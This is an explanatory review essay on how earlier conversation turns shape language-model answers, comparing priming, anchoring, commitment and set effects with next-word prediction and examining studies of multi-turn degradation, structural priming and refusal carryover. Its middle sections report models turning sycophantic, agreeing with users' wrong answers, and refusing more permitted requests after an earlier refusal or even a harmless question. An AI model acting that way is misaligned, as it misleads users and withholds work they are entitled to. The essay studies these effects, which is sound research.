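# Priming, Anchoring, Commitment and Set Effects in Language Models: Where the Comparison with Human Psychology Holds and Where It Fails

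## What carryover means in people and in language models

People's judgements depend partly on what they have just seen, said or done. Someone who has just heard a high figure tends to give a higher estimate, and someone who has signed a petition is more likely to donate to the same cause. Psychologists' names for such effects include priming, anchoring, commitment and consistency, and set effects. Large language models' answers also depend on earlier parts of a conversation in ways the current task does not call for, and researchers often use the same terms for this. Carryover is a neutral term for any such influence, in people or in models. The psychological terms also imply claims about why the influence arises and what would stop it, and those claims may or may not hold for a model.

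### The invented tree trunk

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a conversation in which a user gives Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, a school word problem one fact at a time. The problem asks how much money John makes from a tree. The user first says that the tree is 80 feet tall. The model assumes it is a cylinder 10 inches across, though the user gave no diameter, and calculates a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. When told that John can use 80% of the tree, the model takes 80% of that volume. When told that he cuts the usable part into 4-foot logs, it divides by the volume of one log and gets 16.3 logs. Each log makes five planks, and each plank sells for $1.20, so the model calculates a total of $97.80. The correct answer is $96, because 64 usable feet make 16 logs, which make 80 planks.

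The diameter alone would not have caused an error, because it cancels out when one volume is divided by the other, and exact arithmetic would still have given 16 logs. But the model calculated the cylinder's volume as 44.2 cubic feet instead of about 43.6, and used the wrong figure in every later step. When Huang and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with a placeholder and reran the last turn, the model worked in feet and answered $96.

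Three descriptions fit this case, and each attributes the carryover to a different cause. The model may have been anchored, because its later figures all depended on a number it had in view. The obvious remedy would then be to remove the number or ask for reasons why it might be wrong. The model may instead have been committed, having asserted that the tree was a cylinder and then stayed consistent with that assertion. In that case, it should help to make the assertion easy to drop, for example by telling the model that the diameter was only a guess. Or the model may have been stuck in a set, having found a method (working by volume) and kept to it when using lengths would have been simpler. A hint about another method might then help.

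Huang and colleagues also switch between such words. They describe this model as "committed" to its assumptions. In a different conversation, they describe an earlier tutorial as "anchoring" a reply. They also say that when a chatbot kept patching its own broken code, its earlier patches had set up a "frame". These words are harmless as loose descriptions, but the choice of word matters when someone bases a remedy on it.

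Some influence of earlier text is what the user wants. In another of their examples, the user asks for code that uses UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat map, and later asks for t-SNE, a rival method, instead. The model has to use the earlier request to know what "instead" refers to. Carryover is only the unwanted influence. In this example, the model reused the distance measure it had picked for the UMAP code, which put a bug into the new program.

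### Four concepts from psychology

Priming means that exposure to one item makes a related item easier to process, or makes a person more likely to produce it. People recognise the word "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "bread".

Anchoring is the movement of an estimate towards a number seen beforehand. The number can be quite irrelevant to the quantity in question.

Commitment and consistency is the tendency to align later attitudes and actions with earlier ones. In *Commitment and Consistency*, Isenberg and Brauer attribute it to people's desire to maintain their self-concept and present an acceptable image to others.

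A set effect, also called mental set or Einstellung, occurs when a person keeps using a method that worked before even though a better one is available or the old one now fails. The person may be able to find the better method, and does find it when they haven't used the old one first.

Some of these concepts assume more than others about the person or system they describe. Priming requires little more than associations between items. Commitment, as Isenberg and Brauer explain it, requires a self with an image to maintain, so it is by far the hardest of the four to apply to a computer program.

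### How a conversation reaches a model

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and in ordinary use they stay fixed. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of these probabilities, the log-probability, because the log-probability of a whole sentence is then a simple sum over its tokens:

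$$\log P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Here *c* is the context, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next word, including the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and any documents or instructions. Carryover is a change in the probabilities caused by changing a part of *c* that ought not to matter.

The model reads its context through attention. At each position in the text, the network gives every earlier position a weight and mixes in information from it according to that weight. A number from six messages back can therefore directly affect the next word, without anything having "kept it in mind" in between. The context window limits how much text the model can read, and Anthropic's *Context windows* puts that limit at a million tokens for many Claude models.

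A model trained only to predict the next word continues documents and is not very good at conversation. Further training, called post-training, teaches it to follow instructions and take turns. Each turn is one message, labeled as coming from either the user or the model (the "assistant" role). Anthropic trains Claude on alternating user and assistant turns.

Nothing in the model changes between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that a developer who builds a chatbot on Claude sends the full history with each new message, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request as independent. Both companies also offer to store the history so that the developer sends only what is new. The model still works from the whole transcript, and OpenAI still bills for the earlier text at every turn.

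A language model treats whatever is in the assistant's turns as its own earlier replies, whether or not it wrote them. OpenAI illustrates the conversation format with a knock-knock joke in which the developer writes every line, including the "Who's there?" attributed to the model, and the model continues from there. Anthropic also permits assistant turns that Claude didn't write. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the assistant's earlier replies in real conversations with unrelated filler. In one answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler, which it had not written, saying that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

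A reasoning model writes out a long working before it answers, and this can also become context for later turns. According to Anthropic, the working stays in context by default on most newer Claude models, while the software strips it out on older ones. Bad patterns in the working can carry over this way. In a conversation about recipe software that Huang and colleagues examined, Qwen3-4B's working in the first turn contained about 30 items beginning with "Also". Two turns later, with that text still in context, the working contained more than 50. With the earlier replies removed, the model wrote its working in ordinary paragraphs.

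Two more terms describe what a model does simply because it predicts text from text. In-context learning is a change in behaviour caused by examples in the context, with no change to the weights. A model given four English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fifth English word will probably continue with the French. A context window effect is a shift towards the content or tone of earlier text that follows from predicting the next word, with no self or motive involved. Documents mostly continue as they began, so a text that treats a tree as a cylinder near the top tends to do so further down, and a good predictor will reproduce that regularity. Any psychological explanation of carryover in models has to explain it better than next-word prediction does.

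Products that seem to remember their users put stored text back at the top of the context, where the model reads it like any other text. ChatGPT gained a memory feature in April 2024, at first as a list of saved notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that now condenses past chats into context for new ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, begins each session with a fresh context and loads files of notes into it, which Anthropic says Claude treats as context. The weights change only if the company later trains on the chats, which personal ChatGPT users control through a separate setting, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

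### Occurrence, moderators, removal

When we call a model anchored or committed, we borrow a concept from human psychology. That concept predicts whether an effect occurs and in which direction, what makes it stronger or weaker (its moderators), and what removes it. We refer to the checks on these predictions as the tests of occurrence, moderators and removal. The concept can pass or fail each test separately.

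Commitment correctly predicts the carryover in the tree example, where the model kept to what it had written. Its predictions about what strengthens the effect are more interesting because they are specific. Isenberg and Brauer report that a commitment binds people more strongly when they make it in public, feel they chose it freely, have to take some action to make it, and cannot take it back. Next-word prediction gives no obvious reason to expect these conditions to matter, so if they also strengthened a model's carryover, that would be some evidence that the human concept applies.

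Other moderators don't help distinguish commitment from context window effects. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) use "carryover effects" in a narrower sense, to mean that a behaviour such as refusing a request becomes more likely once it has occurred. They found that the effect weakened when a conversation jumped between unrelated topics. Both explanations would lead us to expect this, since a small first request also has to be relevant to a larger one to make people more likely to agree to it.

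Showing that carryover occurs is the easiest test, but it provides little evidence about how to remove it. Anchoring, commitment, set effects and plain next-word prediction all imply that an early mistake will lead to related mistakes in later answers, so observing this pattern cannot show which explanation is right. A remedy has to act on the cause, and these explanations imply different causes.

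In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) found that 15 models did 39% worse on average when a simulated user gave out the facts of a task over several turns than when they received the whole task at once. One cause they identify is that models answer too early and then rely too heavily on those answers. With a muddled colleague, most people would start by restating the whole problem clearly. Laban and Hayashi tried this with two OpenAI models from 2024, across programming, database, tool-use and arithmetic tasks. It helped, but full recovery required a new conversation. GPT-4o scored 59.1 out of 100 when the facts came piecemeal, 76.6 when a final message then listed them all, and 90.9 when the same kind of list was the only message in a new conversation. Restating the problem thus recovered a little over half of the loss for GPT-4o and a little under half for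 the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

### The clean-slate run

The new conversation in that experiment is a clean-slate run, in which the model gets the same question without the earlier material suspected of influencing its answer.

Researchers can find out what a language model would have done without a passage by deleting it from the context and running the model again. The weights are identical in both runs and the context is the only record of the conversation, so the deletion puts the model in exactly the position it would be in if it had never read the passage. People cannot erase a number they have heard, and they remember answering the same question before. Psychologists therefore compare different people. In the typical design that Isenberg and Brauer describe, some participants get a small request before the large one and others get the large one straight away. The difference between the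 groups is an average, and it does not show what any particular participant would have done otherwise.

The position is exact, but the answer still varies because software picks the words partly at random. Even with the randomness set to its minimum, Laban and Hayashi found a gap of around 30 points between the 90th and 10th percentile runs of the same multi-turn task. A single pair of answers, like the $97.80 and the $96, is therefore little more than an illustration. A proper comparison needs many runs with the suspected text and many without it.

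The effect of deletion also depends on what is deleted. In the tree example, Huang and colleagues kept the user's messages, so the model still had its facts. When they deleted whole histories, the answers got substantially worse, because many questions make no sense without what came before. Deletion also shortens the text, and models tend to do worse with long contexts whatever is in them. To separate length from content, they had an AI judge check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for errors and habits carried over from earlier replies. It flagged 104. For 96 of these, they replaced the earlier replies with filler of the same length, using random Wikipedia passages or, in the cases about code, random Python snippets. They then generated the answers again, and the judge flagged none. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a judge looking for errors inherited from earlier replies will find hardly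 any when those replies are random text. It does suggest that these particular errors came from the content of the replies, but the test doesn't measure how many other errors length alone causes.

Copies of the deleted material can survive elsewhere. If a model has reasoned about the 10-inch trunk, its reasoning may still mention the trunk after the reply that introduced it is deleted. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* advises developers who remove sensitive or injected text from a conversation to also remove all the reasoning that comes after it. An ordinary new ChatGPT chat may still include details from the old one, because memory can carry them over. The closest option to starting fresh is a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" option, which OpenAI says leaves out existing memories and custom instructions.

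Even a careful clean-slate run shows only that the deleted text mattered, not why. One way to investigate the reason is to edit the transcript instead of cutting it, for instance by leaving the cylinder calculation in place but attributing it to another model. The pull should weaken if it came from the model's commitment to its own words, and stay the same if the number alone was enough to cause it.

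## Measuring how far earlier turns shape later ones

Simhi and colleagues tried to measure carryover with a single number. They tracked three behaviours across long conversations, using two datasets for each. Hallucination meant giving a wrong answer to a trivia question. Refusal meant turning down a request from SORRY-Bench or Do-Not-Answer, two collections of unsafe or provocative prompts. Sycophancy meant letting the user's manner decide the answer. In one sycophancy dataset (S-neg), the user claims expertise and states a wrong answer, and a sycophantic model agrees. In the other (S-pos), the user admits they are usually wrong and then gives the right answer, and a sycophantic model fails to confirm it.

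The study tested three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model had 100 conversations of 20 alternating turns on every dataset. The questions came from the dataset and did not depend on the model's earlier replies. Each conversation opened with a scripted example, which in the refusal datasets included the reply "I refuse to answer that question." Software labelled the replies by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and a manual check of 900 replies found that 6.5% of the labels were wrong.

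### The transition matrix and its trace

The labels turn each conversation into a string of yeses and noes. Simhi and colleagues treat the string as a Markov chain with two states, which means that the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. Write + for an answer that shows the behaviour and − for one that doesn't. Four probabilities then describe the chain:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}P(+\mid +) & P(-\mid +)\\ P(+\mid -) & P(-\mid -)\end{pmatrix}$$

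The top row gives the chances after an answer with the behaviour, and the bottom row gives them after an answer without it. The trace is the sum of the two diagonal entries, which are the chances of staying in the same state. If the previous answer makes no difference, both rows are (*p*, 1 − *p*), and the trace is *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 however common the behaviour is. A trace above 1 means answers tend to repeat the previous answer's state.

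On SORRY-Bench, averaged over the three models, a refusal followed a refusal with probability 0.90, and a non-refusal followed a non-refusal with probability 0.67:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.90 & 0.10\\ 0.33 & 0.67\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{Tr}(T)=0.90+0.67=1.57$$

One eigenvalue of such a matrix is always 1, and the two eigenvalues add up to the trace, so the second is 0.57. This equals the difference between the chance of a refusal after a refusal (0.90) and after a non-refusal (0.33). In a Markov chain, that difference is multiplied by 0.57 with each further exchange, so it falls to 0.32 after two exchanges and about 0.19 after three.

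Do-Not-Answer gave a similar trace of 1.59. Traces were lower on the sycophancy datasets, at 1.33 (S-pos) and 1.14 (S-neg), and lowest on the trivia datasets, at 1.13 and 1.12. The mean over all six datasets was 1.31. Simhi and colleagues also ran GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the four non-refusal datasets. GPT-5's traces ranged from 1.02 to 1.23. Opus 4.5 scored 1.40 on S-pos but 0.99 on S-neg, which indicates no dependence.

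Simhi and colleagues then looked inside the open models. A network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which defines a direction in a high-dimensional space. They recorded these numbers at the start of each answer, averaged them separately for answers with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angles ranged from 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and from 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between angle and trace was 0.78. Simhi and colleagues conclude that a model with a wide angle can become "geometrically trapped" in its current behaviour.

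### What similar neighbours do to the trace

To make the conversations coherent, Simhi and colleagues ordered each dataset so that each question was followed by the most similar one remaining. This makes the trace harder to interpret, since a model may refuse two requests in a row because the first refusal influenced the second or because both requests were about the same objectionable thing.

Economists face this problem when they study unemployment. People who have been out of work once are more likely to be out of work again, and *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two possible reasons. Unemployment may itself damage a person's prospects, which Heckman calls true state dependence, or some people may have been at higher risk all along, in which case the dependence is spurious. Heckman illustrates the difference with people drawing balls from urns. In the true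 case, drawing a red ball adds more red balls to that person's urn, which changes the odds of later draws, while in the spurious case each urn has its own fixed mix and earlier draws only reveal what it is. Researchers who study social networks face a similar problem. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that observing that friends behave alike cannot generally establish whether they influence each other or became friends because they were alike.

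A small example shows how much similar questions can do by themselves. Suppose a dataset has two equally common topics, and a model refuses 90% of requests on one and 30% on the other. Neighbouring requests always share a topic, and within a topic each answer is independent of the last, so there is no carryover. The model refuses 60% of requests overall, and refuses two neighbours in a row with probability (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. It answers both with probability (0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 0.25. Therefore:

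$$P(+\mid +)=\frac{0.45}{0.60}=0.75,\qquad P(-\mid -)=\frac{0.25}{0.40}=0.625,\qquad \mathrm{Tr}(T)=1.375$$

That is higher than the mean trace Simhi and colleagues report, even though the model in the example has no memory of its previous answer. In general, when neighbours share a topic and earlier answers don't affect later ones, the trace exceeds 1 by the variance of the refusal rate across topics divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall refusal rate. In the example, the excess is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375.

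The SORRY-Bench figures are easy to match this way. If 70% of requests belong to topics that a model refuses 98% of the time, and 30% to topics that it refuses 28% of the time, the two diagonal probabilities are 0.90 and 0.68, almost exactly the published pair. The trace alone therefore can't rule out a mix of topics with no carryover, though this example doesn't show that SORRY-Bench divides up like that or that carryover is absent.

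Simhi and colleagues also found that answers two and three steps back had less influence than the latest one, which looks like a fading memory. Another of Heckman's urn examples produces the same pattern even though no draw affects another. Someone swaps a random portion of the balls after every draw, so the mix drifts and old draws gradually lose their predictive value. A chain of similar questions drifts from topic to topic in much the same way.

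Shuffling the questions lowered the mean trace from 1.31 to 1.06. Simhi and colleagues take this to mean that carryover depends on a coherent conversation. It may, but shuffling would also lower the trace if topics were producing it, because random ordering breaks the link between neighbouring questions. The small remainder is more useful because topics can't explain it. A trace of 1.06 suggests that an unrelated exchange shifts the next answer by about 6 percentage points, though this varies a good deal. The trivia datasets fell to 1.00 and 1.01, and S-pos stayed highest at 1.12.

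Shuffling the questions barely changed the angles. Llama's angle on SORRY-Bench went from 67 to 69 degrees, so a wide angle evidently doesn't trap a model by itself. Some of the angle may reflect subject matter, because the requests a model refuses also differ in subject from those it answers.

### The same question after different answers

Another of Simhi and colleagues' tests does separate the two readings. They cut the pool to 200 questions before sorting it, so that the same question appeared in several conversations, and kept only questions that had followed both an answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. If the model refuses the same request more often after a refusal than after a non-refusal, the request's topic can't be the reason. They ran this test only on Llama.

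The published table for this test seems to have its two row labels swapped. As printed, Llama hallucinates after a hallucination 29% of the time on Natural Questions and 70% on TriviaQA, the two trivia datasets, but in the main results the rates are 74% and 44%. Swapping the labels back restores the main pattern on all six datasets. The sum of the two rows, which serves as the trace, is the same either way.

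| Dataset | Similar questions together, three models | Shuffled, three models | Same question compared, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench (refusal) | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Do-Not-Answer (refusal) | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| S-pos (sycophancy) | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| S-neg (sycophancy) | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Natural Questions (hallucination) | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| TriviaQA (hallucination) | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

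All six sums stay above 1, which is evidence for carryover, but most are much smaller than the headline figures, and their mean is 1.10. Refusal drops the most and is no longer the highest, while S-neg hardly changes. The comparison is rough because the last column covers one model and a selected set of questions. Some of the sums are also based on very little data. The two TriviaQA percentages, 32.43 and 70.27, equal 12/37 and 26/37, which suggests a sample of 37 questions, so a single question would account for the whole excess over 1.

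The test also can't separate the effect of the previous answer from that of the previous question, because it holds only the current question fixed. A request that drew a refusal was probably nastier than one that didn't, and a nasty request might make a model respond more cautiously afterward whether or not it refused.

Simhi and colleagues also counted how often Llama gave mixed answers to the same question, showing the behaviour in one conversation but not in another. The share ranged from 9% on TriviaQA to 33% on S-pos. Conversation history therefore seems to change some answers, but mixed answers don't show in which direction. Mixed answers were slightly more common in shuffled conversations on Do-Not-Answer and TriviaQA. Simhi and colleagues say their work does not strictly demonstrate causality.

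### What a sound measurement needs

Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the history instead of observing it. They ask the same question after a history in which the model showed the behaviour and after a neutral history of equal length, and they sample many answers in each case. Because the question is the same, its topic cannot explain a difference in the answers. Only the history differs, and the change can be as small as hiding one earlier answer. The neutral history controls for the effect of conversation length.

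The question also has to make sense by itself. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had a model answer the last message of 180 real conversations with and without the earlier turns. In an estimated 44.7% of cases, the answers differed enough to change what the user would do. But much of that difference is legitimate use of context, and answers written with the full conversation scored higher on average. Tannenbaum also sampled only one answer per condition and used no neutral history. Self-contained questions are not rare, since Huang and colleagues put them at 36.4% of user turns in the conversations they analysed.

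Statistical adjustment is a weaker substitute for a swap. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures delusion-linked behaviours in chatbots, varies how much of a conversation the chatbot sees. It also fits a statistical model that separates the effect of context length from the effect of how often the same behaviour appeared in earlier replies. This is better than ignoring length, but a user who drew out a behaviour five times may be about to invite it again, in which case the behaviour's past frequency partly reflects the user.

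In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) intervene on the earlier turns. They recorded conversations in which the user gives a task's facts over several messages, then replayed the same user messages to five models with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged." Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, because larger gains and losses partly offset each other. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that call software functions and fell by 0.13 on programming tasks, where earlier replies presumably held useful code. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.15.

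Length made little difference here. On a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the original reply with a single "Acknowledged" raised the score by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the reply's length raised it by 0.068. The match is approximate because it counts words, not tokens. Deletion can also shift every later word to an earlier position in the text, which might affect the answer. To avoid this shift, *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) hid earlier replies from five open models that answer questions about videos, while leaving the positions of the remaining text unchanged. Accuracy still rose by 2 to 13 points.

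Single runs were unreliable here too. Li and colleagues chose 60 conversations in which replacing a single reply had made a large difference, and repeated the replacement twice with randomness set to its minimum. Only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times. Rerunning a conversation that went wrong will also improve some answers by chance, so for 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B they regenerated the last answer with the history untouched. Answers after neutral histories still scored about 0.36 higher than these regenerated answers. The study measured task performance, so it doesn't show whether a particular behaviour tends to repeat.

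*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) comes closest to the full standard. Each of nine models received the same 60 requests, word for word, ten times under each condition. A typical request was to name the one advertising agency most complacent about problems it has long known about. The request either opened the conversation or followed one earlier exchange, in which the user asked a harmless factual question on the same subject, made an outrageous demand on another subject, or made an outrageous version of the request itself. The models usually refused the outrageous demands. The table gives the percentage of final requests that four of the models granted.

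| Model | Cold | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After refusing the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 44.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 35.3 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

The Haiku 4.5 results show why the neutral history matters. The model refused nearly everything after refusing one unrelated request, but answering one harmless question had exactly the same effect. With only the cold and unrelated-refusal columns, we would have attributed the effect to the refusal. Opus 5 complies more often after refusing an unrelated request than after answering a harmless question. Its probability of not complying after an unrelated refusal (0.56) plus its probability of complying after a harmless question (0.11) gives the equivalent of a trace of 0.67, well below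 1.

Jordan's design compares a harmless question on the final request's subject with a refusal on an unrelated subject, so it mixes the effect of refusing with the effect of changing the subject. Jordan suggests adding a harmless question on an unrelated subject. The design also let the models determine the length of their earlier replies.

The 60 requests all follow one template, and results on other requests differ. Jordan ran a smaller test using public benchmark requests that a given model sometimes refuses. These are more similar to Simhi and colleagues' refusal data. On the five models with at least 20 such requests, an earlier refusal of a different request lowered compliance by about 6 to 28 points, while a harmless opening question changed it by no more than about 5 in either direction. Refusal does seem to carry over on these requests, even for Opus 5, although Jordan sampled only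 one answer per request in each condition.

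## Priming: words and sentence forms that make themselves likelier

Of the four concepts, priming is the one a language model could most plausibly show in the full human sense. The methods also carry over well, since priming researchers compare the same sentence after two histories that differ in a single respect, and Jordan's refusal experiment aimed for something close to this. The term itself causes difficulty because psychologists use it for at least three effects, the most famous of which has mostly failed to replicate.

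### Three human effects with one name

In the usual experiment on semantic priming, people see a string of letters and press a key to say whether it is a word. They answer slightly faster if a related word came just before, as when "nurse" follows "doctor". The average effect is very reliable, but its size for any particular pair of words is hard to reproduce. Hutchison and colleagues measured the effect in 768 people for the Semantic Priming Project in 2013.

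Structural priming is the reuse of a sentence form. English has two ways to describe a gift: "The chef gives the swimmer a hat" (the double-object form) and "The chef gives a hat to the swimmer" (the prepositional form). In 1986, Kathryn Bock showed that people who have just encountered one of these forms tend to use it again when they describe an unrelated picture. In 2016, Mahowald and colleagues pooled results from 73 articles on the effect. They estimated that speakers who would otherwise use a form half the time use it about 63% of the time after a prime (the earlier sentence) that shares no words with the new one, and about 77% of the time when the two share a word. They found no clear sign of publication bias.

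Behavioural priming is the claim that words can change how people act. Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported in 1996 that students who had unscrambled sentences containing words about old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with infrared timing and found no difference. In their second experiment, people walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to. A 1998 study reported that people who had thought about professors scored 13 percentage points higher on trivia questions than people who had thought about football hooligans. When 23 laboratories repeated it with 4,493 people, the difference was 0.14 points.

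Words in a prompt can change what a model does, and a model told to think about professors might well do better at trivia. But calling that behavioural priming would explain it by a human effect that larger studies couldn't find, so the name wouldn't help us predict what would strengthen or remove the improvement.

*Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that related words in the context shift a model's predictions, an effect called semantic priming. It cites a 2023 study by Digutsch and Kosinski, who found that overlap in meaning predicted this effect more strongly in GPT-3 than in people. Structural priming is the better test case because researchers can keep the meaning of the prime fixed and change only its form.

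### Measuring the pull of a sentence form

In *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) introduced the measure that most later studies use. Take a target sentence *T* in form X, and two primes that say the same thing in forms X and Y. The priming effect is

$$PE(X)=\log P(T_X\mid P_X)-\log P(T_X\mid P_Y)$$

Real sentences have tiny probabilities, around 10⁻¹⁸ in this study, so an example needs friendlier numbers. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, offer these invented ones:

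| Target sentence | After a double-object prime | After a prepositional prime |
|---|---|---|
| Double-object | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Prepositional | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With natural logarithms, the priming effect is log(0.04/0.03) = 0.29 for the prepositional form and log(0.02/0.01) = 0.69 for the double-object form. Michaelov and colleagues instead measure the prepositional sentence's share of the two targets' combined probability, which rises from 0.03/0.05 = 60% after a double-object prime to 0.04/0.05 = 80% after a prepositional one.

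The odds of a prepositional sentence rise from 1.5 to 4, a ratio of 2.67, and the natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.98, is the sum of the two priming effects. This ratio is the one to compare with human results, since experimenters also count how often speakers choose one form over the other. Sinclair and colleagues compare each priming effect with human results separately, but a single effect also reflects anything about a prime that makes all later sentences likelier, an influence that cancels out in the sum.

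### From GPT-2 to multilingual models

Sinclair and colleagues built Prime-LM, a collection of about 1.3 million prime and target pairs. In its core set of gift sentences, prime and target share no words, not even "a" or "to". A typical pair has the prime "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and the target "The professor sent the tea to the band". They also tested active and passive sentences.

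Among the versions of GPT-2, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo tested, only GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL showed a positive priming effect for all four sentence forms (active, passive, prepositional-object and double-object). In GPT-2 Large, 65% of prepositional-object targets and 72% of double-object targets were more probable after a prime of the same form than after one of the alternative form. In other models, the effect favored one form over its alternative. In DialoGPT-Small, for example, a passive prime raised the probability of an active sentence more than an active prime did.

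Larger models leaned more strongly toward one sentence form. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) tested GPT-2 Large and versions of Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral and Zephyr with about 7 billion parameters each. Only 26% to 38% of sentence pairs showed a positive effect in both directions, whereas people usually show positive effects for both forms. The chat version of Llama 2 leaned the most.

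Part of this lean comes from how priming is measured. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" begin with the same four words. If a double-object prime makes "The girl gave the" likelier, measured double-object priming rises and measured prepositional priming falls by the same amount. Jumelet and colleagues therefore also measured both effects from the fifth word onward. For the Llama 2 chat model, the correlation between the two priming effects weakened from −0.76 to −0.52, so the shared opening explains only part of the lean.

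Sentences in the same language often share small words, and a model could be matching those instead of the form. Testing priming across languages avoids most of this problem. Michaelov and colleagues gave seven models from the XGLM and PolyLM families the sentences from eight experiments on bilingual people. All seven showed priming from English to Dutch, and six showed it from Dutch to English for gift sentences. Between German and English, only one model showed a reliable effect in one direction and two in the other, though the human effect was also small. Greek passives primed English passives in all five XGLM models but in neither PolyLM model, whose training data contained no Greek.

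The Polish result conflicts with the Greek one, which looks like a neat control. Four models showed reliable priming from Polish to English, including three XGLM models that had no Polish in their training data, according to Michaelov and colleagues. The one XGLM model that was trained on Polish showed no reliable effect. The three without Polish may have relied on related languages, stray Polish text or surface cues such as sentence length. The cross-language results are good evidence that models respond to more than repeated words, but weaker evidence that the languages share an abstract grammar like the one linguists attribute to bilingual speakers.

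### Repeated words, nonsense and distance

Structural priming thus passes the test of occurrence, if unevenly. The human literature also makes fairly specific predictions about its moderators.

In people, repeating the verb strengthens structural priming, while repeating most other words does little. In earlier experiments, the verb came right before the primed form and the subject didn't, so position might have explained the verb's effect. A 2026 article, *The lexical boost in structural priming*, reports an experiment that reversed the order of verb and subject. Repeating the verb still strengthened priming, and repeating the subject still did not.

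As in humans, a repeated verb boosted priming in GPT-2 Large more than repeated nouns did. But for active and double-object sentences, the largest boost came from repeating only function words such as articles and prepositions, which human structural priming does not depend on. Jumelet and colleagues traced the boosts word by word and found that a repeated noun became more likely at its own position but had no effect elsewhere, so it wasn't really strengthening the sentence form. A repeated verb had an effect much closer to the human boost, because it also changed the model's predictions for the words after it. After a double-object prime with the same verb, the next noun was more likely to refer to a person.

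Pucci and colleagues asked seven small base models (models with no post-training) to finish sentences such as "The man sent the". The models produced double-object and prepositional sentences most often after a prime in the same form, even when compared with a prime in the other form. Beginning the new sentence with a noun from the prime increased double-object priming in all seven models and prepositional priming reliably in six. Pucci and colleagues describe this as an effect of coherence, but accept that the repeated word may be responsible.

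Models differ from people more clearly when the prime is nonsense. A grammatical but meaningless sentence such as "the waitress brunks the book to the monk" primes people about as well as a sensible one does. When Sinclair and colleagues used primes like "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", GPT-2 Large's priming effect shrank for passive and double-object sentences and became negative for active and prepositional ones.

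In people, the tendency to reuse a sentence form can survive ten intervening sentences, but the extra boost from a repeated verb fades quickly. Sinclair and colleagues tested distance in language models by placing the prime at different points among short filler sentences such as "you might come", keeping the total length the same. In GPT-2 Large, priming of the gift sentences dropped drastically when three fillers came between prime and target, though priming of active and passive sentences dropped less. So some of the priming that lasts in people was short-lived in this 2019 model. Priming also grew as the researchers added matching primes, up to five, as it does in people. But they compared all of these contexts with a single non-matching prime, so some of the growth may come from the longer text.

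Post-training seems to make the benefit of repetition depend on the distance between repetitions, at least for single words. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) had 15 models classify nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other items between presentations. In the base models, the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers had grown by 5.0 to 6.9 by the fourth presentation, however many items came between. An increase of 5 multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 150. In five of the eight post-trained models, the benefit shrank reliably with distance, and in two models repetition ended up hurting.

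Forty people did a shorter version with ten nouns. Repetition cut their average response time from 648 to 539 milliseconds, and the gain shrank with distance, as it did in most of the post-trained models. But repetition never hurt people's performance. People also gained more on rare words (131 milliseconds) than on common ones (87), while word frequency made no difference to the models.

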